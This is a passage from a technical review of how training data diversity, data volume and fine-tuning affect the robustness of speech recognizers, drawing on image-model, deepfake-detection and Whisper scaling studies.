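Researchers had already investigated a similar puzzle with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to match images with text, so it can classify photos by comparing them with the names of possible objects, without fine-tuning on labeled examples. Typical ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 points of accuracy on a newer version of the ImageNet test, but CLIP loses only 6. Like Whisper, CLIP had more data, different data and a different training method than the less robust models.

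In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested several of these explanations using effective robustness. They recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained one set of models to match the photos with their captions and another to predict the usual ImageNet labels. Both sets followed roughly the same line, so learning from captions didn't by itself make a model more robust.

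Next, they trained a model on YFCC, the collection of captioned Flickr photos, with almost no use of language. It learned first from the images alone, then from labels the researchers assigned when an object's name appeared in a caption. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. The two models had similar effective robustness, which was higher than that of ImageNet models.

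Fang and colleagues also found that neither the wording of the object names at test time nor the type of training objective explained CLIP's robustness. They ruled out data size by citing the earlier experiments in which random subsets of a training set gave the same effective robustness. They concluded that a more diverse training distribution was the main cause.

The experiments show that changing the source of the images changes robustness, but they don't isolate the effect of diversity, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many ways. YFCC's advantage also shrank when Shi and colleagues added a second reference set.

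*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested diversity more directly by mixing sources. The researchers trained CLIP models on six collections, including Flickr photos, Reddit posts, Wikipedia images and stock photos from Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, for example, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on objects seen from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

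They then kept the total at 15 million images and replaced half of the YFCC images with images from LAION, another web collection. The resulting models had an effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone. Changing the proportions moved effective robustness smoothly between these two levels, and using all 30 million images didn't change the pattern. Mixing therefore made the training data more varied but left the models less robust than those trained on the better source alone.

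Nguyen and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Each training collection has a direction θ that best separates two classes, and each test set has a direction of its own, θ_ref or θ_shift. After the same Φ⁻¹ rescaling that Miller and colleagues used, models trained on a collection fall on a line with slope

slope = [ρ_shift · cos(θ_shift, θ)] / [ρ_ref · cos(θ_ref, θ)]

where ρ measures how strong the signal in a test set is compared with the noise. A collection therefore makes models more robust if its direction is closer to that of the shifted test. The amount of training data cancels out. If a mixture has n₁ examples from one source and n₂ from another, its direction is their weighted average:

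θ_mix = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The slope for the mixture then lies between the slopes for its two sources.

If mixing sources affected speech recognizers as it did the image models, adding audiobooks to a collection of conversations would make a recognizer less robust on dinner-party recordings, relative to its LibriSpeech score. Its WER on those recordings might not rise, because the extra data could still make it more accurate in general. Facebook's joint recognizer beat every single-corpus recognizer on unfamiliar recordings, but it also had more hours of training data. Ngo and colleagues compared whole collections without varying the proportions of two sources, so their experiment can't show whether the same dilution happens in speech.

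The image studies are therefore most useful to speech researchers as examples of how to separate possible causes. Their numerical results are less likely to apply to speech, because an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of objects, whereas a speech recognizer must produce a sequence of words. Training on web speech also depends on transcripts that closely match the audio.

### Experiments on detecting fake speech

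Fake-speech detection is another audio task, and researchers can easily control its training data by generating more. A detector decides whether a recording is of a real person or the output of a speech generator. The usual measure of its performance is equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the setting where the proportion of fakes it misses equals the proportion of real recordings it wrongly flags.

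In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection*, Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) varied the number of speech datasets separately from the amount of data taken from each. They used eight datasets of real speech and made fake versions with the same four generators. In one comparison between training sets of 50,000 recordings, using an eighth of each of the eight datasets gave better results on ten outside test sets than using all of one dataset. Varying the number of generators gave a similar result, and the best overall performance came from 16 generators with only 2,500 fake recordings from each.

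This is close to an ideal test of breadth at equal size, but a closer match between training and test languages could explain some of the benefit. Four of the eight datasets are English and four are Chinese, and most of the test recordings are in one of these two languages. A detector trained on a single dataset therefore lacks one of the languages that training on all eight would include.

Huang and colleagues also combined 12 existing collections, totaling 6,400 hours, which gave an average EER of 3.29%. Limiting how many recordings each combination of speech source and generator could contribute left only about 200 hours but lowered EER to 2.77%. Keeping all the data and sampling the smaller groups more often lowered it further, to 2.34%. The improvement therefore came from balancing the groups and didn't require discarding data. Two of the ten tests resembled the training data, so this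 experiment is a less strict test of unfamiliar recordings.

In *Exploring the Scale and Diversity of Speech Anti-spoofing Datasets*, Yi, Xue and colleagues (2026) first varied the amount of training data while keeping the speech generation methods fixed. Detectors often did best on other datasets when trained on only 10% or 20% of the recordings. The researchers then built a small training set from 1,000 fake recordings for each generation method in four existing datasets, plus 10,000 real recordings. They trained detectors on this set and tested them on three collections that had supplied none of its data.

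| Training set | Hours | Generation methods | Average EER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small combined set | 94 | 53 | 13.03 |
| SpeechFake-BD | 859 | 30 | 17.52 |
| SpoofCeleb | 1,982 | 10 | 19.67 |
| CD-ADD | 278 | 5 | 21.65 |
| ASVspoof5 | 604 | 8 | 27.92 |

The combined set had the lowest EER with less than a twentieth of SpoofCeleb's hours. But it drew on four datasets with different speakers and recording procedures, so the number of generation methods wasn't the only difference. CD-ADD did better than ASVspoof5 with fewer methods and fewer hours, which suggests other properties of the data matter too.

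Speech recognizers probably need more hours of training data than these detectors. A detector looks for traces that generators leave in the sound, and thousands more recordings from the same generator may add little. A recognizer has to learn a large vocabulary and many pronunciations, so it can still learn something new from more speech of a familiar kind. Both detection studies also started from XLS-R, a model pre-trained on about 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages, and the best detector in the table learned from its 94 hours only after that pre-training.

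### More speakers at the same number of hours

Small transcription experiments support part of the detection result. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (Yong, Pratap and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a multilingual model on five hours of American audiobook speech and tested it on speakers with non-native accents. CER was 17.3% with an hour from each of five speakers and 15.7% with 20 minutes from each of 15 speakers. More speakers also helped in Spanish and Mandarin at equal hours. With only one American speaker, increasing the audio up to 40 hours improved the model on American accents, but its CER on non-native accents stayed at around 20%.

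Increasing the number of accents had little effect. With 20 English speakers at an hour each, replacing up to four of the Americans with people with other accents didn't consistently lower CER. But the added accents were all native ones, such as Irish and Canadian, and each came from a single speaker, so this is a weak test of whether more varied accents would help with non-native speech.

*Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) also found that extra speakers helped mainly with unfamiliar recordings. With the number of synthetic training utterances fixed, increasing the number of cloned voices from 5 to 40 lowered WER on a different corpus from 22.6% to 20.8%, while 80 voices gave no further benefit. On the corpus that matched the training data, WER stayed between 17.0% and 17.9% regardless of the number of voices.

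That difference may explain why Whetten and colleagues found little benefit from choosing varied audio for pre-training. At about 12,600 hours, selecting recordings for variety in acoustics or meaning did no better than choosing at random, within the margin of error. Selecting for varied speakers lowered WER from 18.5% to 18.0%, but made no significant difference in a similar experiment with about 1,250 hours. The original collection was already diverse, and the test recordings came from the same mixture of sources, so even the random selection covered the kinds of speech in the test.

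## Changing the number of hours

To study the effect of size alone, researchers train the same model on random subsets of one collection. If lectures make up a tenth of the collection, they make up about a tenth of a random subset, so the mix of sources stays nearly the same as the number of hours falls.

However, subsampling may also change the number of speakers. *More Speaking or More Speakers?* (2022) describes LibriSpeech subsets built to vary the number of speakers and the number of hours separately. The 100-hour part has 251 speakers with about 24 minutes each, so a random tenth of its clips would still include almost all of them. In a web collection, where many people appear in only one video, a random tenth of the videos would lose most of the speakers. Subsampling therefore tests size while keeping breadth nearly fixed, and any benefit from more hours may partly come from more speakers.

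### Whisper on fractions of its data

Radford and colleagues trained medium-sized Whisper models (769 million parameters) on 0.5% to 8% of the full collection and compared them with the same model trained on all of it. The English column below shows the average across 12 datasets, and the last column shows the average across the languages in Fleurs that Whisper's training data covers. The hours of English transcription are estimates that assume each subset had the same proportion of English transcription as the full collection.

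| Total hours | Estimated English hours | English WER (%) | Exponent since previous row | Fleurs WER (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,405 | 2,200 | 30.5 | – | 92.4 |
| 6,811 | 4,400 | 19.6 | 0.64 | 72.7 |
| 13,621 | 8,800 | 14.4 | 0.44 | 56.6 |
| 27,243 | 17,500 | 12.3 | 0.23 | 45.0 |
| 54,486 | 35,000 | 10.9 | 0.17 | 36.4 |
| 681,070 | 438,000 | 9.9 | 0.04 | 29.2 |

The exponent measures how quickly errors fall as data grows. If WER is proportional to h^(−α), where h is the number of hours, then two rows of the table give

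α = ln(WER₁ / WER₂) / ln(h₂ / h₁)

For the first doubling, this is ln(30.5 / 19.6) / ln(6,811 / 3,405), or about 0.64. At that rate, tripling the data would halve the errors. For the last step, it is about 0.04, so each doubling would remove less than 3% of the errors, and halving them would take about 26 doublings.

Radford and colleagues offer two explanations for the slowdown. The models may be under-trained for so much data, in which case longer training and larger models would help. Or speech recognition may be near the point where more data stops improving performance.

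For English, the evidence favors the second explanation. Large V2 is larger than Medium and was trained for longer, but it averages only 0.2 points lower on the test sets other than test-clean. Whisper large-v3 was trained on over six times as much audio as Large V2, but it averages only 0.4 points lower (11.7% against 12.1%) on the 14 short-clip sets that Ngo and colleagues use.

For other languages, under-training is more plausible. Their error rate also fell more slowly in the last step, with the exponent dropping from about 0.3 to 0.09, but at 29.2% it can hardly have been close to human performance. Larger Whisper models kept improving in other languages, while the gains in English shrank.

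The English results fit a curve with a floor well:

WER = E + A · h^(−α)

Here E is the part of the error that more data doesn't remove. With E set to 9.8%, the remaining errors in the six rows are 20.7, 9.8, 4.6, 2.5, 1.1 and 0.1 points, which roughly halve with each doubling of the data. Six averages are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the last remainder is close to rounding error. But if E is a real floor, the medium model had almost reached it by 54,486 hours. The floor could come from mistakes in the reference transcripts, speech too indistinct to transcribe, or weaknesses in the web captions that every subset shares.

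Radford and colleagues used validation loss to decide when to stop training on each subset, because a model trained repeatedly on a small subset starts to memorize it. The smaller runs therefore probably had less training as well as less data, which complicates the comparison a little.

### Variety with few hours

The model trained on the smallest subset, 3,405 hours of varied web audio, averaged 30.5%, while wav2vec 2.0 Large, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks, averaged 29.3% on recordings other than test-clean. By this rough comparison, which Radford and colleagues don't make, the model trained on varied audio was no better than the one trained only on audiobooks.

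The comparison is rough because the test lists differ. Whisper's 12 sets seem easier than the 13 behind the wav2vec 2.0 average, since the full-data medium model averages 9.9% on the 12 sets and Whisper Medium averages 13.0% on the 13. The small-data Whisper would probably do worse on those 13 sets.

Other differences put Whisper at a disadvantage:

- Radford and colleagues used no artificial distortion of the audio, relying on the variety in the data to prevent overfitting. That is reasonable with 680,000 hours but probably not with 3,405.
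- wav2vec 2.0 had pre-trained on its recordings without transcripts before it learned to transcribe them, so it could get more out of each hour.
- Only about 2,200 of Whisper's 3,405 hours were English transcription. The model also had to learn other languages and translation, which Radford and colleagues found lowers English accuracy in small models trained with moderate computing power.
- Whisper learned from web captions of uneven quality, and wav2vec 2.0 from the text of the books.

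A few thousand hours of varied speech can work much better than the smallest Whisper subset did. Facebook's joint recognizer was trained on 4,500 hours from five corpora and clearly beat every recognizer trained on just one of them on unfamiliar recordings. The smallest Whisper subset therefore probably gave poor results because of the combination of few hours, imperfect captions and a training method designed for far more data. Doubling the subset to 6,811 hours lowered the average word error rate to 19.6%, below the 23.0% that the best LibriSpeech recognizer averaged on its own list of tests.

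The model trained on 3,405 hours could still have had high effective robustness. Radford and colleagues don't report its test-clean score, but if that score was poor, an average of 30.5% elsewhere might be better than expected from it, as with Whisper Tiny.

### OLMoASR from 50,000 to a million hours

Ngo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a larger scale, using only English audio. They trained a 74-million-parameter model on each of six portions of OLMoASR-Mix, their filtered web collection: about 50,000, 220,000, 440,000, 680,000, 880,000 and 1 million hours. They kept the total amount of audio seen constant, so smaller portions were repeated more often. The settings they list for all their models imply a total of about 2.2 million hours of 30-second segments, which would be roughly 45 passes through the smallest portion and just over two through the largest.

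On short clips, average WER fell by 0.9 points between 50,000 and 220,000 hours, then stayed about level up to 880,000. Using the full million hours lowered it by another 1.5 points. Ngo and colleagues put the total improvement at 2.1 points, but the two drops add up to 2.4, and rounding can't explain the whole difference. The figures would agree if WER rose by about 0.3 points between 220,000 and 880,000 hours.

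The amount of data does not easily explain the drop at the end. Quadrupling the data from 220,000 to 880,000 hours brought no improvement, so it would be odd for the last 18% increase to bring more than all the earlier ones. Chance differences between training runs may be responsible. Without the last step, nearly 18 times as much data improves the result by only about 0.6 points.

Even the full 2.1 points is a small gain from 20 times as many hours. The main OLMoASR model of this size averages 16.6%. Near that level, a gain of 2.1 points corresponds to an exponent of about 0.04, the same as in Whisper's last step. On long recordings, the improvement was only 0.6 points. By contrast, filtering out bad transcripts had improved a smaller model by 16.5 points while removing more than half of its data.

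Ngo and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small or needed longer training, or that the data may have needed more filtering. Results from their largest models partly test whether size was the problem. Retraining the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 680,000 hours instead of 440,000 lowered its average from 13.0% to 12.6% on short clips but raised it from 11.4% to 11.5% on long recordings. Extra hours therefore didn't produce large gains in a much larger model either, at least over this range.

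Developers have kept adding data anyway. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR used about 40 million hours. If the exponent stayed at 0.04, going from Whisper's 680,000 hours to 40 million would lower an average WER of 9.9% to about 8.5%. But nobody could collect that much audio in exactly the same mix, so the actual effect would also depend on what the new recordings contained.

### More of the same or something new

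In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) repeatedly halved the 180,000-hour multilingual collection behind OWSM, down to 11,250 hours. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on the full collection and on each smaller version, using the same number of updates every time, so only the number of hours changed. For a sixth model, they added a new source, 180,000 hours of YouTube audio from a cleaned part of YODAS.

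On Fleurs, recognition of Korean, Polish and Dutch barely improved between 22,500 and 180,000 total hours of training data but improved greatly with YODAS. Chen and colleagues conclude that adding data without adding diversity soon stops helping. They are more cautious in their conference summary, where they call the data-scaling results "less conclusive" than those for model size but still rank diversity above quantity.

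The new source also added many hours in some languages, so the results don't all support this conclusion equally well. YODAS increased the Korean transcription data from 1,000 hours to nearly 12,000, a larger increase than any in the first part of the experiment. The Polish data grew from 300 hours to 765. Dutch provides the best evidence that the new source itself helped, because its data grew only from 1,700 hours to about 2,900, and an earlier eightfold increase had done little.

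Adding YODAS roughly doubled the English data, from 73,000 hours to 148,000. Chen and colleagues plot the results by language but don't list the error rates or discuss English separately. The original English data was already varied, so English is a weaker test of added variety than a language with only one or two sources.

In the same study, increasing the model from 250 million to 9 billion parameters, with the 180,000-hour collection fixed, lowered average WER on six English tests from 12.1% to 6.3%. Results from a single model size can therefore understate the value of more data, because a model that lacks the capacity to learn from the extra hours will level off early. All six tests come from corpora in the training mix, so the lower WER doesn't show an improvement on unfamiliar speech.

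*AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) tested lip-reading with two versions of Auto-AVSR, which can transcribe speech from video of a speaker's mouth without the sound. One version was trained on 1,759 hours of video and the other on 3,448. For one kind of recording, the extra data made almost no difference.

| Test set | Contents | WER with 1,759 hours (%) | WER with 3,448 hours (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
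| LRS2 | BBC television | 35.05 | 14.65 |
| LRS3 | TED talks | 31.14 | 19.10 |
| TCD-TIMIT | Read sentences | 59.09 | 43.18 |
| GRID | Six-word commands | 83.92 | 66.53 |
| LombardGrid | Speakers hearing loud noise | 94.69 | 78.69 |
| RoomReader-AV | Zoom conversations | 113.20 | 110.07 |

Jain and Harte conclude that more broadcast video won't solve the problem of spontaneous conversation, and that training probably needs to include conversations. Many turns in RoomReader-AV are a single word such as "yeah", and speakers often look away from the camera.

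However, this result is weak evidence about the effect of training-set size. Both versions had a WER above 100% on the conversations, which is worse than an empty transcript would score, and a test this difficult may not reveal modest improvements. The same Auto-AVSR system had a WER of 25.40% on these conversations when it used only the audio, so audio speech recognition wouldn't necessarily face the same difficulty.

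The larger training set also added new sources, including LRS2, which explains at least part of the large gain on BBC television. Neither version had trained on the collections of commands, read sentences and speech in noise, so the 16- to 17-point gains there could come from more hours, more varied video, or both.

More hours still help in languages with less data. *Monsoon* (2026) reports fine-tuning Whisper Medium on spontaneous speech in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, using 1,000 randomly chosen hours per language, 2,000 hours, or the full corpus of about 3,500. Going from 1,000 hours to the full corpus cut errors by 11% to 14% on the IndicVoices test collection and by 21% to 25% on Vistaar, a group of other test collections. None of the error curves had leveled off.

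These reductions correspond to exponents of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, well above the 0.04 at the end of the English experiments. Here too, factors other than the number of hours mattered. At equal volume, the project's procedures for checking and selecting recordings cut errors by 10% to 39% compared with a conventional collection method. Some of these reductions were larger than those from 3.5 times as many hours.

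### Average error and effective robustness

Radford et al. and Ngo et al. report only average errors for their models trained on subsets of the data, so neither experiment shows whether effective robustness increases with the amount of training data. In image classification, training on random subsets changed models' accuracy but kept them on the line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift.

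*Deep Speech 2* offers an early hint that speech behaves similarly. The researchers trained a model on random samples of their English data and tested it on regular and noisy recordings. Increasing the training data from 120 to 12,000 hours reduced WER from 29.23% to 8.46% on the regular set and from 50.97% to 13.59% on the noisy one. The noisy error rate was 61% to 75% higher than the regular one at every training set size, and the researchers concluded that more data had helped both equally.

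The noisy recordings may have resembled the training data, because the researchers had added noise to 40% of the training clips. They suspected that adding speakers, environments and microphones would lower errors much faster than adding hours at random, but they didn't have the labels to test this.

*Distil-Whisper* (2023) describes smaller, faster copies of Whisper Large V2, trained on different amounts of audio to reproduce the original's transcripts. It reports each copy's error rates on validation recordings, separating the 11 datasets used in training from three that weren't.

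| Training hours | WER on 11 familiar sets (%) | WER on three unfamiliar sets (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 435 | 17.1 | 13.8 |
| 871 | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| 1,742 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| 3,483 | 13.3 | 7.8 |
| 6,966 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| 13,933 | 12.8 | 7.4 |
| 21,770 | 12.6 | 7.4 |

The unfamiliar sets have lower error rates because they are easier. Errors on them fell by 46% over the whole range of hours, compared with 26% on the familiar sets, which might suggest that more hours made the model more robust.

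But when the two error rates are plotted on logarithmic scales, a straight line through the first and last rows predicts the other five unfamiliar error rates to within half a point. The line's slope is about 2, so a 1% cut in familiar errors goes with a cut of about 2% in unfamiliar ones. The larger training sets moved the model along this line, much as larger training sets did for image classifiers, so there is little sign that effective robustness changed.

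This is still indirect evidence about training a recognizer from scratch. The researchers copied Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the audio, and kept it fixed, so only the small decoder learned from the new recordings. Even the copy trained on 435 hours used an encoder trained on 680,000 hours. A more direct test would train recognizers from scratch on different amounts of web audio, then score them separately on LibriSpeech and on other recordings. Ngo and colleagues have released their code and the identifiers of their training recordings, so other researchers could run this test.

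## Fine-tuning a broad recognizer on one domain

Recognizers trained only on audiobooks do poorly on phone calls and meetings. They may never have learned to handle such speech because their training data was too narrow, or they may have lost the ability when they were fine-tuned on audiobooks. The LibriSpeech recognizers can't show which explanation is right, because most of them were trained almost entirely on audiobooks at every stage and so had no broad ability that fine-tuning could remove.

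To test the second explanation, researchers need a recognizer that already copes with many kinds of speech. They fine-tune it on one kind and compare its WER on other kinds before and after, which is what Taori and colleagues' relative robustness measures. Radford and colleagues left fine-tuning Whisper for future work, and expected it to improve results wherever good transcribed speech is available.

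Effective robustness is less useful for judging a model fine-tuned on one domain. If fine-tuning lowers the model's WER on that domain and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, effective robustness falls even though the model is no worse on any domain. The practical concern is a rise in WER on other domains.

### Before-and-after tests

In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, Gündüz (2026) fine-tuned Whisper models for Turkish and Kazakh with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. Carvalho and colleagues, who trained Whisper on ten corpora at once in their Portuguese experiment, updated all the weights. The table gives WER in percent before and after fine-tuning.

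| Tuning data | Hours | Updates | Inside the tuning domain | Outside it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish, mostly podcasts | 997 | Low-rank | Media recordings: 12.2 → 9.0 | Fleurs with noise and compression: 10.9 → 13.5 |
| Turkish, more varied | 875 | Low-rank | YouTube broadcasts: 20.3 → 17.0 | Fleurs: 8.3 → 8.2 |
| Kazakh read speech | 12.5 | Low-rank | Fleurs: 33.2 → 31.9 | Separate mixed corpus: 57.4 → 58.6 |
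| European Portuguese | 347 | Full | Ten familiar tests: 15.6 → 8.5 | Brazilian Portuguese: 22.2 → 27.0 |

The first Turkish model ranked first on a public leaderboard's media recordings. On the leaderboard's private set of noisy recordings, its word error rate (WER) was 12.8%, against 11.9% for the Whisper model it came from. Outsiders can't inspect that set, so a test on Fleurs is better evidence. A research center at Gündüz's university took 100 Turkish Fleurs sentences and prepared 20 versions of each, with different amounts of noise and audio compression. Fine-tuning raised the average WER by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.2), even though the training data included 8.3 hours of Fleurs. WER on the clean versions also rose, from 6.6% to 9.2%.

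Fine-tuning on narrower data reduced accuracy more. When Gündüz trained the model further on 478 hours of speech, just over half of it synthetic news, the model's average word error rate (WER) on the Fleurs test rose to 15.3%.

Developers can easily miss this kind of loss. One of Gündüz's later models had a WER of 7.5% on 120 clips from a pool of broadcasts that also supplied training data, compared with 8.0% for the original model. On the Fleurs test, its WER was 1.3 points higher than the original's. Gündüz recommends using at least one test set from a separate source when choosing between models.

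Fine-tuning made the Kazakh model less accurate on a corpus that had supplied none of the tuning data. WER rose most on podcasts, by 4.0 points. It fell by 5.7 points on parliamentary speeches, though that improvement is uncertain after accounting for the fact that Gündüz compared six kinds of speech. Gündüz suggests that WER fell there because prepared speeches resemble the read speech in the tuning data. The speeches also left the most room for improvement, since the original model had a WER of 85% on them.

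### Losing a language

The Portuguese model also lost accuracy beyond Brazilian Portuguese and English. Its average error rate on 21 languages in Fleurs rose from 12.1% to 16.3%. Carvalho and colleagues didn't standardize the Fleurs text before scoring, so changes in punctuation or capitalization could account for some of that increase. They did standardize the English text, so such changes don't explain the loss in English.

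Other studies found much larger losses. *Adapting Where It Matters* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning on Turkish and Mandarin raised a multilingual recognizer's English WER from 11% to over 93%. Gündüz cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 12 hours of Irish raised Whisper's LibriSpeech WER from 3.7% to 8.8%. In *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025), fine-tuning Whisper to translate rare words destroyed its ability to transcribe Chinese.

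These experiments show that fine-tuning can remove abilities, but a model that loses its ability to recognize English may still handle unfamiliar recordings in its new language better than before, as the Portuguese model did. The Turkish and Kazakh tests measure robustness more directly, because they change only the kind of recording, not the language.

### When fine-tuning does little harm

Gündüz's second Turkish model did as well as the original on Fleurs, with a WER of 8.16% against 8.26%, and made 16% fewer errors on YouTube broadcasts. Gündüz had switched to a larger version of Whisper, used more varied spontaneous speech, removed Fleurs from the training data and averaged three saved copies of the model. Gündüz made these changes together, so it is unclear which one helped.

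The test was also fairly easy. Gündüz used other Fleurs recordings to decide when to stop training, which favors the tuned model on Fleurs. The model had also seen only about a third of its training data when the run ended. But a longer run through all the data didn't measurably worsen the Fleurs result, so the short run probably isn't why the drop on Fleurs was small.

Gündüz fine-tuned Whisper and MMS, a multilingual recognizer that predicts text for each slice of audio, on the same 12.5 hours of crowdsourced Kazakh speech. Gündüz then tested both models on five other kinds of recording from the same corpus. Whisper's WER rose by 2.2 points, while MMS's fell by 3.5. Each model's WER moved in the same direction in all three of its training runs.

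Gündüz suspects that Whisper's decoder, a component MMS lacks, learned the phrasing of the fine-tuning data. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two models also differ in size, pre-training and room for improvement. Testing it would require fine-tuning the encoder and decoder of one model separately.

Some of the apparent harm from fine-tuning may come from the model producing too much text rather than from poorer recognition. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper on small amounts of speech in seven languages. At first the tuned models did worse than the original, which had an average WER of 29.7%. When the researchers limited how much text the models could produce, the tuned models' average WER fell to 26.0%.

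### The case for fine-tuning

Chan and colleagues found that fine-tuning SpeechStew on a specialized domain, the dinner-party recordings of CHiME-6, cut its errors there by 29%. The billion-parameter version improved by a similar proportion, from a word error rate of 53.7% to 38.9%. This almost matched the 38.6% of a strong older-style system that used a separate language model.

The broad training was essential to this result. A billion-parameter model pre-trained only on audiobooks learned nothing useful from CHiME-6. Broad training also made fine-tuning faster. The smaller SpeechStew model reached its best validation score after 4,000 training steps on CHiME-6, while a model of the same size trained only on CHiME-6 took 60,000 and still did much worse. Chan and colleagues didn't retest the tuned models on the original seven corpora, so the experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning made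 them less accurate on that data.

Broad recognizers also have much room to improve on children's speech. DrivenData's *Speech Recognition for Early Learning* presents pasketti-word, an open model from a 2026 public competition. Its developers fully fine-tuned the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR on 372 hours of speech from more than 3,600 children. On held-out recordings, the model's WER was 31% for ages three and four, 11% for ages five to seven and 10% for ages eight to eleven.

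DrivenData says the new models make roughly half as many errors as leading open alternatives. For pasketti-word, the alternatives were Whisper and KidWhisper, a version of Whisper tuned on a smaller amount of child speech. DrivenData started from a different model, Qwen3-ASR, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fine-tuning and how much from the base model. The scores by age cover only children, so the model may have become worse at transcribing adults, such as a teacher in the same classroom. The scores also pool several corpora, so they don't show how well the model does on a child corpus it wasn't trained on.

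The Portuguese experiment did test on unfamiliar child corpora. None of its ten tuning corpora was a collection of children's speech, but WER for children aged three to six fell from 42.3% to 25.3%. A recognizer can therefore improve on children's speech without training on many children's voices, perhaps by learning the language variety or its transcription conventions.

### Learning how a test writes things down

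*Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (Akeret, 2026) investigated how much of a gain can come from transcription style. Swiss German has no standard spelling, so recognizers usually write Standard German, and one spoken sentence can have several correct transcripts. For example, a speaker might say the equivalent of "has made" where the reference transcript has "made".

Akeret fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 on Swiss broadcasts with professional subtitles, parliamentary debates and online videos. The test set was 5,750 separate recordings of people who read Standard German sentences and spoke them in dialect. Full fine-tuning on 785 hours lowered WER from 28.56% to 25.60%, and continuing to 1,367 hours brought no further gain. The best low-rank model scored on the whole test set had a WER of 26.28%.

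Akeret then fine-tuned the original Whisper on the test set itself. On a sample of 200 test recordings, WER fell from 25.68% to 13.88%, a far larger improvement than training on hundreds of hours of other Swiss German speech had produced. Akeret concludes that low error rates on this test mainly reflect a match with its conventions rather than an understanding of dialect. But training on the test set also lets a model memorize the sentences, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from learning the conventions and how much from memorization.

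In a second analysis, Akeret got a better estimate of the role of style by using a rule-based program to sort the tuned model's transcripts into those with real mistakes and those that conveyed the right content in other words. Transcripts with the right content accounted for about 11 points of the 25.6% WER. A manual check of 60 transcripts showed that the program had often labeled differences in style as mistakes, so the true share due to style may be even larger.

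Published results are consistent with this. Akeret describes a Swiss German model with a WER of 12.1% on a test set whose transcripts followed the same conventions as about half of the model's training data. None of the test sentences were in that training data. But the test set and the version of Whisper were both different, so we can't attribute the whole difference in WER to conventions.

Few speech tests allow this much freedom in wording, and English transcription allows much less. Even so, part of a fine-tuned model's gain on its own domain can come from learning that domain's spelling and phrasing. These habits could raise its error rate on other test sets, making the loss of robustness look larger than it is. The effect seems small for the Turkish models, since WER changed by only about 0.3 points when the research center rescored one of them with its own text normalizer.

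### Distorted features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, offer a mathematical explanation of how fine-tuning can do harm. In their simplified model, a network's prediction for an input x is

f(x) = v · Bx

where B turns the input into features that pre-training has learned, and v is a new output layer that combines them. Fine-tuning adjusts both. Each update to B is built from the training inputs, so the features don't change in any direction perpendicular to all of those inputs. The output layer v, though, applies to every input. It adapts to the changed features and then fits the unchanged ones badly.

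Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has found the right feature, B = (1, 1), and v starts at 0. x₂ is 0 in every fine-tuning example. If training adjusts only v, v ends at 1 and the model is right for every input. If training adjusts both v and B in small steps, v ends at about 0.79 and B at about (1.27, 1). The model is still right on the fine-tuning data, because 0.79 × 1.27 is about 1, but for the input (0, 1) it gives 0.79 instead of 1.

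Image classifiers behaved as the theory predicts. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar images and 59% on unfamiliar ones, while training only the output layer averaged 83% and 66%. Kumar and colleagues got the best results by training the output layer first and then the whole network, which beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 on unfamiliar ones. In the example above, v would already be 1 when the second stage began, so the second stage would leave B unchanged.

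The theory fits wav2vec 2.0, which needs a new output layer, better than Whisper, which already has a working one. Distorted features also can't be the only cause of lost robustness. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists results for CLIP, an image model trained on web captions, after training only its final layer on ImageNet, which leaves the features unchanged. ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.3% to 71.8%.

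Several results suggest that updating Whisper's decoder contributes to forgetting. *Replay to Remember* (2023) adapted Whisper to a small German dataset and found that accuracy on German Common Voice fell the most when training updated the whole model or all the decoder layers. Training only the encoder gave a WER of 15.5% on the new data, compared with 2.2% for the whole model. Updating the last six layers of both the encoder and the decoder gave 3.1%, with less forgetting than updating the whole model.

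*Calm-Whisper* (2025) fine-tuned Whisper's decoder on recordings without speech to stop it from inventing words when nobody is speaking. This almost eliminated the invented words but raised WER on LibriSpeech to 100%, the score of an empty transcript. Training only the three attention heads most responsible for the problem reduced the invented words while keeping LibriSpeech WER low.

Akeret found the opposite fault in Whisper after low-rank tuning on clips that usually began with speech almost immediately. The probability the model assigned to its "no speech" marker for silence fell from above 90% to 8.8%, and it began to output stock phrases during the silence before test sentences. Shortening that silence lowered WER from 30.5% to 27.3%.

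### Averaging the weights

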